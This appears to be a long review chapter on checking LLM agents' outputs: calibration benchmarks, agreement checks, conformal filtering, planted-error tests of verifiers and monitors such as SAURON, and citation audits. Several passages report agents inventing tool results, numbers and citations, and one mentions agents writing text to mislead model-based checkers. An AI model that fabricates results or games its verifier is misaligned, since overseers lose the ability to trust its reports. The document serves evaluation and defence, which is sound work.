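*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the test closest to the shop's situation. Six models from six companies worked as analysts with tools and answered 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. They had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of evidence files with every answer. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it held all the documents. The table covers the answers that two of the models gave with a confidence of 90 or above.

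| Model and folder | Answers at 90 or above | Average stated | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, needed documents only | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4% | 17.0 |
| Fable 5, needed documents only | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% | −0.3 |
| Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9% | 4.6 |

A rule that releases any answer with a stated confidence of 90 or above without human review would have released every answer GPT-5.6-sol gave in the first condition, including 21 wrong ones. Fable 5's stated confidence was more informative. In the full folder, it gave six answers a confidence below 60, and five of those were wrong. Applying the ECE formula to the paper's four confidence bands gives about 0.16 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6-sol in the two conditions, and about 0.05 and 0.10 for Fable 5.

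The size of these gaps depends on the labels, which came from a program that looks for the expected answer inside the response. Sánchez audited this program and found that it rejected correct answers written in a different form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Some of the measured overconfidence therefore comes from grading errors. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder came with a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowers that share to about 50%. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because the study had only 41 questions and a single author, who also did the human part of the audit.

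*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of slightly older models. It put 200 multiple-choice questions, written for the benchmark and kept private, to 15 models three times. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. GPT-5 at its standard setting had an ECE of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than several models that beat it, had 0.344. One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had 0.053, better than every model.

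Their headline result, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, is weakly supported. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 83% of questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on 76%, but both have a Brier score of 0.103. There is stronger evidence that some models' stated confidence adds little information. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 57.8% of questions, so stating 57.8% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.244. Its actual confidence scored 0.251, which is slightly worse.

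Results also vary with the task. On filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.27 for Gemini 3, the second-best performer. For most models, trusting the highest-confidence answers would have been unsafe. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with a gap of less than one point between confidence and accuracy at its highest confidence level. On the finance documents, GPT-5.6-sol, a later model from the same company, had a gap of about 16 points at its highest level. The tests differ too much to show why, but a business can't assume that calibration measured on someone else's benchmark will hold for its own task.

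### Agreement as a stand-in for confidence

Because a model's stated confidence is unreliable, many developers ask the question again and treat agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. They may ask the same model again, change the prompt, or ask a different model. Chejarla compared these options on 6,000 questions with eight open-weight models. The main version of the check accepts a model's first answer only if the model gives it again under a different prompt and a model from another company gives it too.

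Agreement among the three answers worked better than the models' stated confidence, scoring 0.852 on the ranking scale compared with 0.663. The agreement check accepted 70% of answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong, compared with 23.6% of all answers. It still accepted 16% of all the errors.

Those errors get through because models tend to make the same mistakes. When the first answer was wrong, the same model, run again with some randomness, repeated the wrong answer in 41% to 77% of cases, depending on the task. The rate was 27% to 55% with a different prompt and 19% to 44% with a different model.

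On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the first answer was right 80.5% of the time. The second model agreed with 90% of the right answers and repeated 44% of the wrong ones, so about 11% of the answers on which the two models agreed were wrong. If the second model's errors had been independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, that share would have been only about 2%. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore state 98% confidence in answers that were right 89% of the time.

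Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of such cases, compared with the third expected from random choice.

How often two models give the same wrong answer varies widely from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scores this overlap, and the scores for four pairs on one set of hard science questions ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. Some questions also have a wrong option that most models choose, so a high score may come from the questions as much as from the pair.

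In Sánchez's finance test, the six models' patterns of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.43, where 0 means unrelated. The provisional regrading halves that to 0.21, so even this measurement depends on the grader. The correlation is positive under both gradings.

Checking agreement also requires answers that a program can compare. Chejarla's program compares one declared field, such as a number, an option letter or a short answer, and always gives the same verdict on the same stored answers. But the answers change between runs, and repeating the model calls changed the decision on 5.2% of items. A paragraph about why refunds rose has no single field to compare. Even if the shop reduced it to a one-word cause, three models given call 7 and a note about the price change would probably all answer "price", because none of them was given the orders.

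### A guarantee from labelled cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can attach a guarantee to any score, including a poor one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to text. Their method deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest is entirely right with a chosen probability. With 100 labelled reports and a 10% error allowance, the shop would proceed as follows:

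1. Split each of the 100 reports into single claims and give each claim a score that should be higher when the claim is more likely to be right. One good score comes from generating the answer five more times and counting how often the claim returns.
2. Have people label every claim as right or wrong.
3. For each report, write down the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. Keeping only claims above that score would have removed every error from that report. A report with no errors gets the lowest possible number.
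4. Sort the 100 numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of reports, α is the error allowance and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest.
5. In every new report, delete each claim that scores at or below the threshold.

This works because the new report has a number too, although we would have to label the report to find it. If the report comes from the same source as the other 100, its number is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%, and in that case the filter removes all the report's errors. The argument assumes nothing about the language model. The result would hold even if the scores were random, but the filter would then delete many good claims.

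The exact guarantee is

P(every claim left in the report is right) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability covers the draw of the labelled reports as well as the new one. It is an average over cases like the labelled ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 reports are weekly summaries and 10 explain a cause. If the filter leaves every summary free of errors and an error in every explanation, the guarantee holds, and a manager reading an explanation is wrong to trust it at 90%. The rate for one particular set of labelled cases can also miss the target. When Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 labelled answers in half at random, over and over, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

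"Right" means whatever the labellers took it to mean. Mohri and Hashimoto did the labelling themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels, and they counted subjective statements as acceptable. If the shop's labellers only compare numbers with the trace, the guarantee covers only the numbers.

The filter can only delete claims, so answers lose content. On short biographies by GPT-4, now an old model, it raised the share of answers without an error from about 25% to about 80% by removing around half the claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on newer models that had reference documents to work from. At strict settings, the filter often left answers with little or no content, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. The researchers propose also reporting how many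 answers still contain a claim, and whether what remains is enough to answer the question.

Deleting a true claim can even create an error. Suppose the agent reports that refunds rose 18% and orders rose 24%. If the second claim scores below the threshold, the filter removes it. The remaining claim is true but misleads the manager, because refunds grew more slowly than orders. The method wrongly assumes that a report is right whenever each of its claims is right. Similarly, deleting one step of an argument can leave the next step unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning.

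### When the data change

The guarantee stops holding when new reports no longer resemble the labelled ones, because a new report's number is then not equally likely to take any place in the order. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee didn't hold when they changed the data or when they added distracting material. They conclude that the labelled cases must closely match those in use.

Ordinary calibration fails in the same way, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 95% of lookups and 50% of explanations right, and 80% of the shop's labelled findings were lookups. Then 86% of those findings were right, so the software assigns each new finding 86% confidence. In December the manager asks more about causes, and half the findings are explanations. Only 72.5% are now right, but the software still assigns each one 86% confidence.

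In published results, calibration varies widely between kinds of question. Abbasli and colleagues' method had an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on ordinary trivia and 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions, where the model was confidently wrong. The form of the answer matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best got 90.5% of multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written answers. The two scores measure different things, but Manrique and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice results overstate how reliable a model is. It would therefore be a mistake to apply calibration measured on such questions to written reports.

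Software can detect some changes, such as a new model version, a new table or a type of question missing from the labelled set. It can then mark the confidence as unresolved, and some systems have a monitor that withholds the answer. But software can't measure how far the error rate has moved without new labels. The shop's labels from January and February all predate the price change, so they may no longer apply to the March finding that the price change is to blame.

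## Experiments with planted errors

To learn what its checks miss, the shop can take findings that an analyst has already confirmed, plant one error in a copy of each, and run the checks on both versions. This is faster than having an analyst label findings by redoing them, because whoever planted an error already knows what it is.

The test gives two rates. The missed error rate, m, is the share of planted errors that the check accepts. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of untouched findings that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a check that rejects every finding has an m of 0 but an f of 1.

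The manager wants to know something else, namely how many of the findings that passed are wrong. This residual error rate, r, also depends on p, the share of findings that were wrong before the check:

r = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The numerator counts wrong findings that pass, and the denominator counts all findings that pass. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 findings, of which 100 are wrong, and the check has a missed error rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Then 20 wrong findings and 855 right ones pass, and r is 20/875, or 2.3%. If 300 of the findings are wrong, r rises to 8.3% with the same check. Planted errors can't be used to estimate p, because the experimenter decides how many to plant.

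The missed error rate also depends on which errors are planted. Suppose the shop's five checks catch every wrong digit and never catch a missing order count. If 80 of 100 planted errors are wrong digits and 20 are missing order counts, the missed error rate is 20%. If 20 are wrong digits and 80 are missing order counts, it is 80%. Both rates are accurate for the same checks, so a buyer can learn very little from either one without the list of planted errors.

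### A test with nothing to find

Developers often test a check without planting anything. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to an electricity grid. During development, the model DeepSeek-R1 had to give the load that one point in a test grid could take. It gave a figure of about 127 MW without running the simulator, but the simulated limit was 3.9 MW.

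Shamseldein's defences include sending capacity questions straight to the simulator and scanning each answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If the scan finds one and the agent ran no analytical tool in that turn, it adds a warning.

The scan would miss some errors. One call to any simulation tool exempts every number in the answer, including numbers the tool never returned, and the pattern doesn't match figures written out in words. Shamseldein acknowledges that the scan works on whole turns instead of single numbers and may miss paraphrased claims.

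How often the scan misses invented numbers is unknown. Shamseldein ran the agent with and without the routing and the scan, using eight capacity questions for each of two models. Both models ran the simulator every time, even without the defences. The count of invented numbers was zero throughout, so the scan had nothing to catch. Shamseldein also used the scan's own patterns to do the counting, so an invented number in an unusual form would have gone uncounted. A dozen planted answers such as "roughly a hundred and thirty megawatts" would have been more informative.

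### Right about every rejection

One small simulation tested a rule-based citation scorer on planted errors. The scorer gives each citation 100 points, subtracts penalties for the age of the source, its web domain and suspicious wording, and rejects the citation if the total falls below a threshold. The scorer's developer mixed 50 genuine citations with 50 fabricated or conspiratorial ones and drew from the mixture at random 100 times. The counts of genuine and fabricated citations are approximate.

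| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Fabricated | 33 | 19 | 52 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

Every citation the scorer rejected was fabricated, but it missed 33 of the 52 fabrications, a missed error rate of 63%. Of the 81 citations that passed, 33 were fabricated, a residual error rate of 41%. Without the scorer, the rate would have been about 50%.

If only 5% of the citations had been fabricated, the same missed error rate would have given a residual rate of 3.2%. That rate would be low mainly because few citations were fabricated in the first place.

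The scorer's rules targeted conspicuous domains and conspiracy language, so invented health claims in ordinary prose tended to pass. The scorer never checked whether a source existed. Doing so would presumably have caught many of the 33, and the audit record at least made the missing check easy to spot.

This simulation has not been peer reviewed, and the 41% is better treated as a worked calculation than as an estimate for any real system. The developer wrote the fabricated entries by hand and gave them different ages from the genuine ones, even though the scorer penalised age, among other things. The 52 draws came from only 50 fabricated entries, so at least one entry must have counted more than once.

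### A correct answer to the wrong question

A much larger experiment planted an error that number matching can't catch. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the independent researcher Bhaskar Gurram used a deterministic validator to re-score 33,583 traces of agents answering questions with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools.

Software planted each error by intercepting the agent's first tool call after the model had written it and changing one argument to a wrong but well-formed value. For example, it changed London to Manchester in a weather request, replaced one patient's number with another's, or moved a date by 180 days. The tool then ran normally, and the agent continued with the result.

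If the agent reports Manchester's temperature as London's, the existence check passes because the call is in the trace, and the number match passes because the tool returned that temperature. Both checks would also pass if the shop's analysis reported January's refunds as February's.

Gurram paired each altered run with a clean run of the same task by the same model. Over 1,085 pairs from seven models, 52.4% of clean runs and 74.5% of altered runs gave wrong answers. Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the clean run was wrong in 47. Many of the altered runs never executed the altered call. Among the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none failed, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% in clean runs to 71.0% in altered runs.

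The agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

Two models seemed immune to the planted errors. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was wrong in about 95% of runs with or without the planted error. It almost never ran a tool, so there was rarely a call to corrupt. It would have looked very good on a test that measured only robustness to planted errors.

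The software around the models encouraged this behaviour. It didn't show them which arguments each tool required, and it ended the run as soon as a model wrote a final answer, even if the model had just written a tool call that had not run. As a result, some models invented tool results in as many as 42.5% of runs. Those rates are out of date. The models are old, and one of them issued tool calls in 61% of runs here, compared with 93.5% through its ordinary calling interface. But with any model, number matching can still miss the error when a well-formed tool call is for the wrong city.

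### Where the validator got its advantage

The validator caught these errors because it ran the correct call in the simulator, rather than relying on the agent's call, and compared the agent's answer with the result. For each task, it had a specification of the tools to call, the arguments to use, the changes that should result and the values the answer must report. Data returned by a call about the wrong city therefore didn't count as evidence.

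Such specifications were possible because a program had generated the questions from templates, so another program could extract the city or date from each question.

Gurram found that, even with templates, 360 of 945 stored specifications in the benchmark (38%) contradicted the question the agent had received. The task generator often drew one random value for the question and another for the specification, so a question about one product came with an answer about another. For other tasks, it ignored a condition such as "if it is in stock".

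Gurram rebuilt the specifications from the questions. Using the stored specifications instead would have lowered measured accuracy on clean runs from 46.8% to 27.5%. The rebuilt specifications also warrant some caution because Gurram wrote the rules for reading the questions while looking at parts of the same data.

### The monitor without a specification

Gurram also tested a monitor that has the trace but no specification. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The number rule is the same kind of grounding check the shop uses, applied to free text. The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per trace.

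On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of all answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold.

Those figures rely on a crude scoring rule that checks for words from a stored reference. When Gurram rescored the tasks that the validator could check, the advantage disappeared. The monitor had withheld 186 answers, and in a separate run without the monitor, the same model got 100 of those tasks wrong. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall is chance, because this model's verdicts differ between identical runs about 15% of the time, but nothing here suggests that the monitor could distinguish wrong answers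 from right ones.

The number rule performed particularly poorly. By the crude scoring, only 24% of the 62 answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall. One reason is that it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The shop avoids this problem by making the agent record its values in separate fields.

Better parsing wouldn't help the tool-error rule catch the planted wrong arguments, because the altered calls produce no error. The rule fired on 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one. Gurram suggests comparing the call with the question instead, so that a call about Manchester fails the check if the question names London. This requires the question but not a full specification. In a replay, the comparison separated altered runs from clean ones, partly because the experiment had planted that kind of mismatch.

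### A pass that covers only the fact tested

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a verifier that combines fixed rules with language models. It grades personal-assistant agents against criteria, for example that the Amazon total in a saved report matches the account data the agent retrieved. A language model investigates each criterion by querying the agent's trace and the final state of the files. When it finds something relevant, it submits a claim with a pointer to the source.

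Software then fetches the source. If the claim is exact, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", it compares the claim with the stored value. An interpretive claim goes to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited text, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence the answer.

The rule about passes is the part most worth copying. Failing a mechanical check is enough to reject a claim, but passing verifies the claim only if it states exactly the fact tested. If the claim goes further, the model has to assess it. "Call 7 returned 590 refunds for March" would pass mechanically, but "Refunds rose to 590 because of the price change" would go to the model, even though the number matches. Similarly, a search of every recorded call can establish that the agent never called the email tool, but not that it never contacted anyone.

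Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON by planting 13 kinds of fault in recorded runs, 49 of each, and pairing every faulty run with a clean one from the same episode. They deleted successful calls, replaced results with error messages, added claims about things the agent had never done, and changed stored values so they no longer matched the report. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. It did worst on actions in the wrong order, where the detection rate minus the false alarm rate was 0.69.

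Other verifiers run on the same pairs include Autorubric, an LLM judge that reads the text it receives, and Gandalf, a judge that can also inspect files. The table's last two columns apply each verifier's rates to a hypothetical 1,000 findings, of which 100 are wrong.

| Verifier | Faults caught | False alarms | Residual error rate | Findings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% | 0.3% | 115 |
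| Autorubric with full trace | 84% | 13% | 2.0% | 201 |
| Gandalf with full trace | 74% | 7% | 3.0% | 137 |
| Autorubric with the request and final reply only | 51% | 68% | 14.5% | 663 |

The judge in the last row, which reads only the agent's own account, flagged sound work more often than faulty work. As a result, a larger share of the findings that pass are faulty than in the original 1,000. This judge would also send two thirds of the findings to a person.

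For each planted fault, SAURON had to decide one criterion that the researchers had written to target that fault. Where they had deleted a call, the criterion was that the call had taken place. The 97% therefore measures how well SAURON detects a fault when someone has already written the right criterion for it.

SAURON missed far more when it had only general questions. TRAIL is a public collection of 148 traces with 841 annotated errors that agents made by themselves. SAURON looked for 21 broad categories of error in each trace. With its strongest model, it located 73% of the marked places in the larger part of the collection and 43% in the smaller part. It got both the place and the category right for 44% and 10%, respectively. Finding the place is harder than giving a yes or no, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 97%. SAURON also beat the other verifiers on this test.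 Still, a company that bought it because of its results on planted faults could find that it misses many more errors than expected.

The planted test was also limited to runs from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing one kind of work. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent might write text that misleads the model-based checks, and the planted faults don't show how well SAURON would work against an agent trained to exploit it.

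### Fixed rules compared with LLM judges

Deterministic checks do not account for the 97%. Sanayei and colleagues switched off parts of SAURON on a smaller set of 860 decisions and measured the change in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The full system scored 0.96. Sending exact claims to the model instead of comparing them mechanically did not change the score and had almost no effect on the cost. Exact claims were fairly rare in this set, and the model handled them well. Accepting interpretive claims without the model's assessment lowered the score by 0.03, and removing access to the trace lowered it by 0.15.

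This is somewhat at odds with Gurram's comparison, where the LLM judges did very badly. On the pairs where the validator measured a 22-point rise in wrong answers, a majority vote of three judges showed a rise of 2.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A crude text match showed a fall of 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still contains most of the expected words.

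However, the judges had much less information than the validator, which had the correct call and its result. The judges compared each answer with a stored description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't give the temperature. The human annotators had the same descriptions and made mistakes for the same reason. Gurram didn't test a judge that also had the correct call and result, so the experiment strongly supports giving a checker the right answer but is only weak evidence for preferring a program to a model.

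The comparison in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* has a similar problem of unequal evidence. Its system, in which a fixed program directs several language models, was tested on 36 tasks where some of an agent's five attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system picked a successful attempt for 30 tasks. A judge that used the same model did so for 24, but it read only the transcripts, while the system could also inspect the files each attempt had left behind. The scoring may also have helped the system, because it gave credit if any attempt tied for first place was a success, and a method with five possible verdicts will produce more ties than one with finely graded scores.

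One of its design choices is relevant to the specification problem. The model that writes the conditions for success never receives the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't weaken them to something like "the provided tests pass".

In these experiments, the evidence a checker had for comparison mattered more than whether it was a program or a model. When both have the same evidence and the question is exact, a program is preferable because its results are repeatable and it costs less. SAURON took about 30 seconds and cost about 21 cents per planted case. Model judges' results also vary with their instructions. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with Gurram's human annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

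### Leaving the verdict to an analyser

A program answers some questions better than the language model it works with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings from static analysis tools, which look for bugs in code without running it. These tools produce many false alarms, but dismissing a warning safely is hard because it requires showing that no possible input can trigger the bug.

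The researchers tested their system, EVIDENT, on 200 real warnings about Android device drivers. They already knew that 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms, though they hadn't planted the bugs themselves. The language model writes a small program that sets up the relevant code, and an analyser called Frama-C/Eva, rather than the model, works out whether the error is possible there for any input. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the analyser rules the error out. All other warnings, including those where the analysis ran out of time, stay on the list for a person to review.

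With GPT-5.5 writing the set-up programs, EVIDENT dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs. Methods that let GPT-5.5 make the decision dismissed more false alarms, but they also dismissed between 11 and 18 of the bugs, so a team relying on the filter would miss 27.5% to 45% of them.

Yet the methods that missed bugs had higher overall accuracy than EVIDENT, by 2.0 to 5.5 points. EVIDENT gave the right outcome on 142 of 200 warnings, or 71%. False alarms outnumbered bugs by four to one, so correctly dismissing a few more of them raised accuracy more than missing bugs lowered it. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked a method that missed more than a quarter of the bugs.

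Missing none of 40 planted errors doesn't prove that the true miss rate is zero. If it were 7%, a sample of 40 would still contain no misses about one time in twenty.

One of the bugs shows how a plausible explanation can be wrong. The code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value as the limit of a loop that writes to a list of 16 items. The value is a 64-bit number and may be negative. For example, −4,294,967,279 passes the check but becomes 17 when the code copies it into a 32-bit variable, so the loop writes past the end of the list. The check looks safe, and both an earlier LLM filter and a manual review had missed the bug. The analyser finds it by following the full range of values through the conversion.

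EVIDENT's weak point is the set-up program, because the language model writes it. If the model limits the input to values from 0 to 16, a reasonable guess about normal use, the analyser will correctly report that the set-up program has no bug, even though the real driver still has one. The refund record has the same weakness, because the agent fills it in.

Li and colleagues deal with this by restricting what the model may choose. Numeric inputs must start with the full range of their type. Software rejects the set-up program if it narrows that range before the driver code starts, never reaches the suspicious line, or skips part of the route described in the warning. When the researchers relaxed the restrictions, or gave the final decision back to the model, the system missed bugs. They claim only that the restrictions catch the common mistakes, not that they guarantee a faithful set-up.

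The method depends on a precisely defined error, such as writing past the end of a list, and an error in a claim like "because of the price change" can't be defined that precisely. The shop could still apply the method's restrictions to its queries. For any finding about monthly refunds, software, rather than the agent, could choose the table, the dates and the treatment of cancelled orders.

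## Audits of LLM reports: working links, unsupported claims, faulty reasoning

Tests with planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find the mistakes models make on their own, researchers compare each citation in a finished report with its source.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations of 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. Each model worked as a research agent, searching the web and writing a report with links. A deterministic parser paired every sentence with the link that covered it, and software tried to open the link. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The tests don't measure whether the evidence is sufficient or complete. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

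| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

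For each of the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of the claims. Almost every GPT-5.4 link worked, yet the judge found more than half of its claims unsupported. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5.

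### How far to trust the judge

The support figures depend on the LLM judge, which Onweller and colleagues tuned by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. They don't name the judge or report how often it agreed with them.

Some of the paper's methods probably lower the scores. The judge had to fail a claim if the page didn't mention it or if the judge was unsure. The parser also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so two sentences of general background followed by one sourced fact could produce two failures. For the topic test, the judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, less than two printed pages. The paper mentions this limit only for that test, but if it also applied to the support test, the judge would have failed any claim whose evidence came further down the page.

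LLM judges also tend to accept more claims than human reviewers do, which would raise the scores. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims that an LLM had also judged. They agreed with the LLM 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the LLM accepted a claim that the researcher did not, so its support rate was about 22 percentage points higher than theirs. Part of the disagreement came from Elicit, a product whose claims confused the researchers, and agreement rose to 75% without it.

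Other audits give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark that found support for 78% of the citations from OpenAI's research agent and 94% of those from Claude with search. The paper itself found that 3% to 13% of the links it tested were fabricated, and it warns that support scores are too high if they assume every link is real. The results from Onweller and colleagues are therefore good evidence that a working link is little assurance that the source supports the claim, but weak evidence of any model's true error rate.

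*GANDR* (2026), a system for writing legal answers, documents its judge much better. A deterministic gate checks that each citation has the right format and leads to a real source, and an LLM judges whether the source supports the claim. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without knowing the LLM's verdicts. The LLM had flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators would have questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. It may have missed more than the remaining one in eight, because the annotators labelled only claims that the tool had extracted from the answer, so any claim it failed to extract could not be counted as missed.

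Researchers rely on LLM judges because human review is slow. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each checked 20 research runs, which contained about 8,800 actions and claims in total. This took each annotator 25 to 50 hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls an agent could make during research, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%, an average drop of 42 percentage points (given as "42%" in the paper). At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages.

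The researchers blame information overload, arguing that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. That is plausible, but more research may also produce longer reports with longer uncited passages, and the parser's rule would then lower the score even if the model cited its sources just as carefully. The starting scores may also rest on very few claims. The paper gives no sample sizes for this test, and 78.6% could be 11 supported claims out of 14, while 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. Much larger samples could produce the same percentages, so this is a reason for caution, not proof that the samples were small. The main comparison raises a similar doubt because it reports 130 queries, yet every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth.

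The decline for GPT-5.4 was also uneven. It lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 more between 10 and 100, and then dropped again at 150. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a shop should be wary of any confidence rule that rewards an agent for citing more sources. An agent can satisfy such a rule by searching longer, and in this test longer searches went with worse support.

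### References a database can't settle

A web link either opens or it doesn't, but it is harder to establish whether a scholarly reference exists. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four older models 144 research questions under five sets of instructions. The models had no search tool and produced 17,443 references. Software looked each one up in two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the candidates:

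s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v.

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement in year and v the similarity of the journal or conference name, each from 0 to 1. The software classifies a reference as existing if the score is at least 0.85, fabricated if the score is below 0.60 or there is no candidate, and unresolved otherwise.

A real paper cited with a slightly wrong title (0.9), half the authors (0.5), a year off by one (0.5) and a loosely matching journal (0.5) scores 0.74. An invented reference with a title very close to a real one (0.95), the same year (1), and the wrong authors and journal (0 each) scores 0.72. The software can't tell the two cases apart, so it leaves both unresolved.

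The lookup left between 36% and 61% of references unresolved, depending on the model and the instructions. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand, including 35 unresolved ones, of which 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 were still unclear. Treating unresolved references as probably real would have been a serious mistake. The references the lookup accepted were much more reliable, with 31 of 32 being real.

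When the models had to cite papers from a set range of years, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the software could confirm fell from 38% to 12%. Nearly all the references had dates within the range, so a check of format and date would have passed them.

GPT-5.5, a newer model, did far better in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026). The study asked it for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, again without search. At low reasoning effort, 12.4% of references were unresolved, and at high effort, 6.8% were. Another 8% to 9% were possible matches, so even at high effort a person would need to look up about three references in each list of 20. The matching rules and questions differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, so the comparison is only approximate. Neither study tested whether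 the references that exist support any claim.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

A finding can also be true and cite good evidence but rest on a bad argument. Someone who reads only the conclusion will miss the flaw, and a benchmark that scores only final answers will not detect it.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) examined LLM reasoning about 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study. A model received the claim and the study, gave a verdict and explained it. The researchers split each explanation into separate arguments and compared these with a published expert review. They accepted an argument if it matched the expert's, or if it differed but the study supported its facts and it was relevant and sufficient for the verdict.

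| Model | Claims correctly judged false | Arguments matching the expert | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 11.9% | 86.9% |

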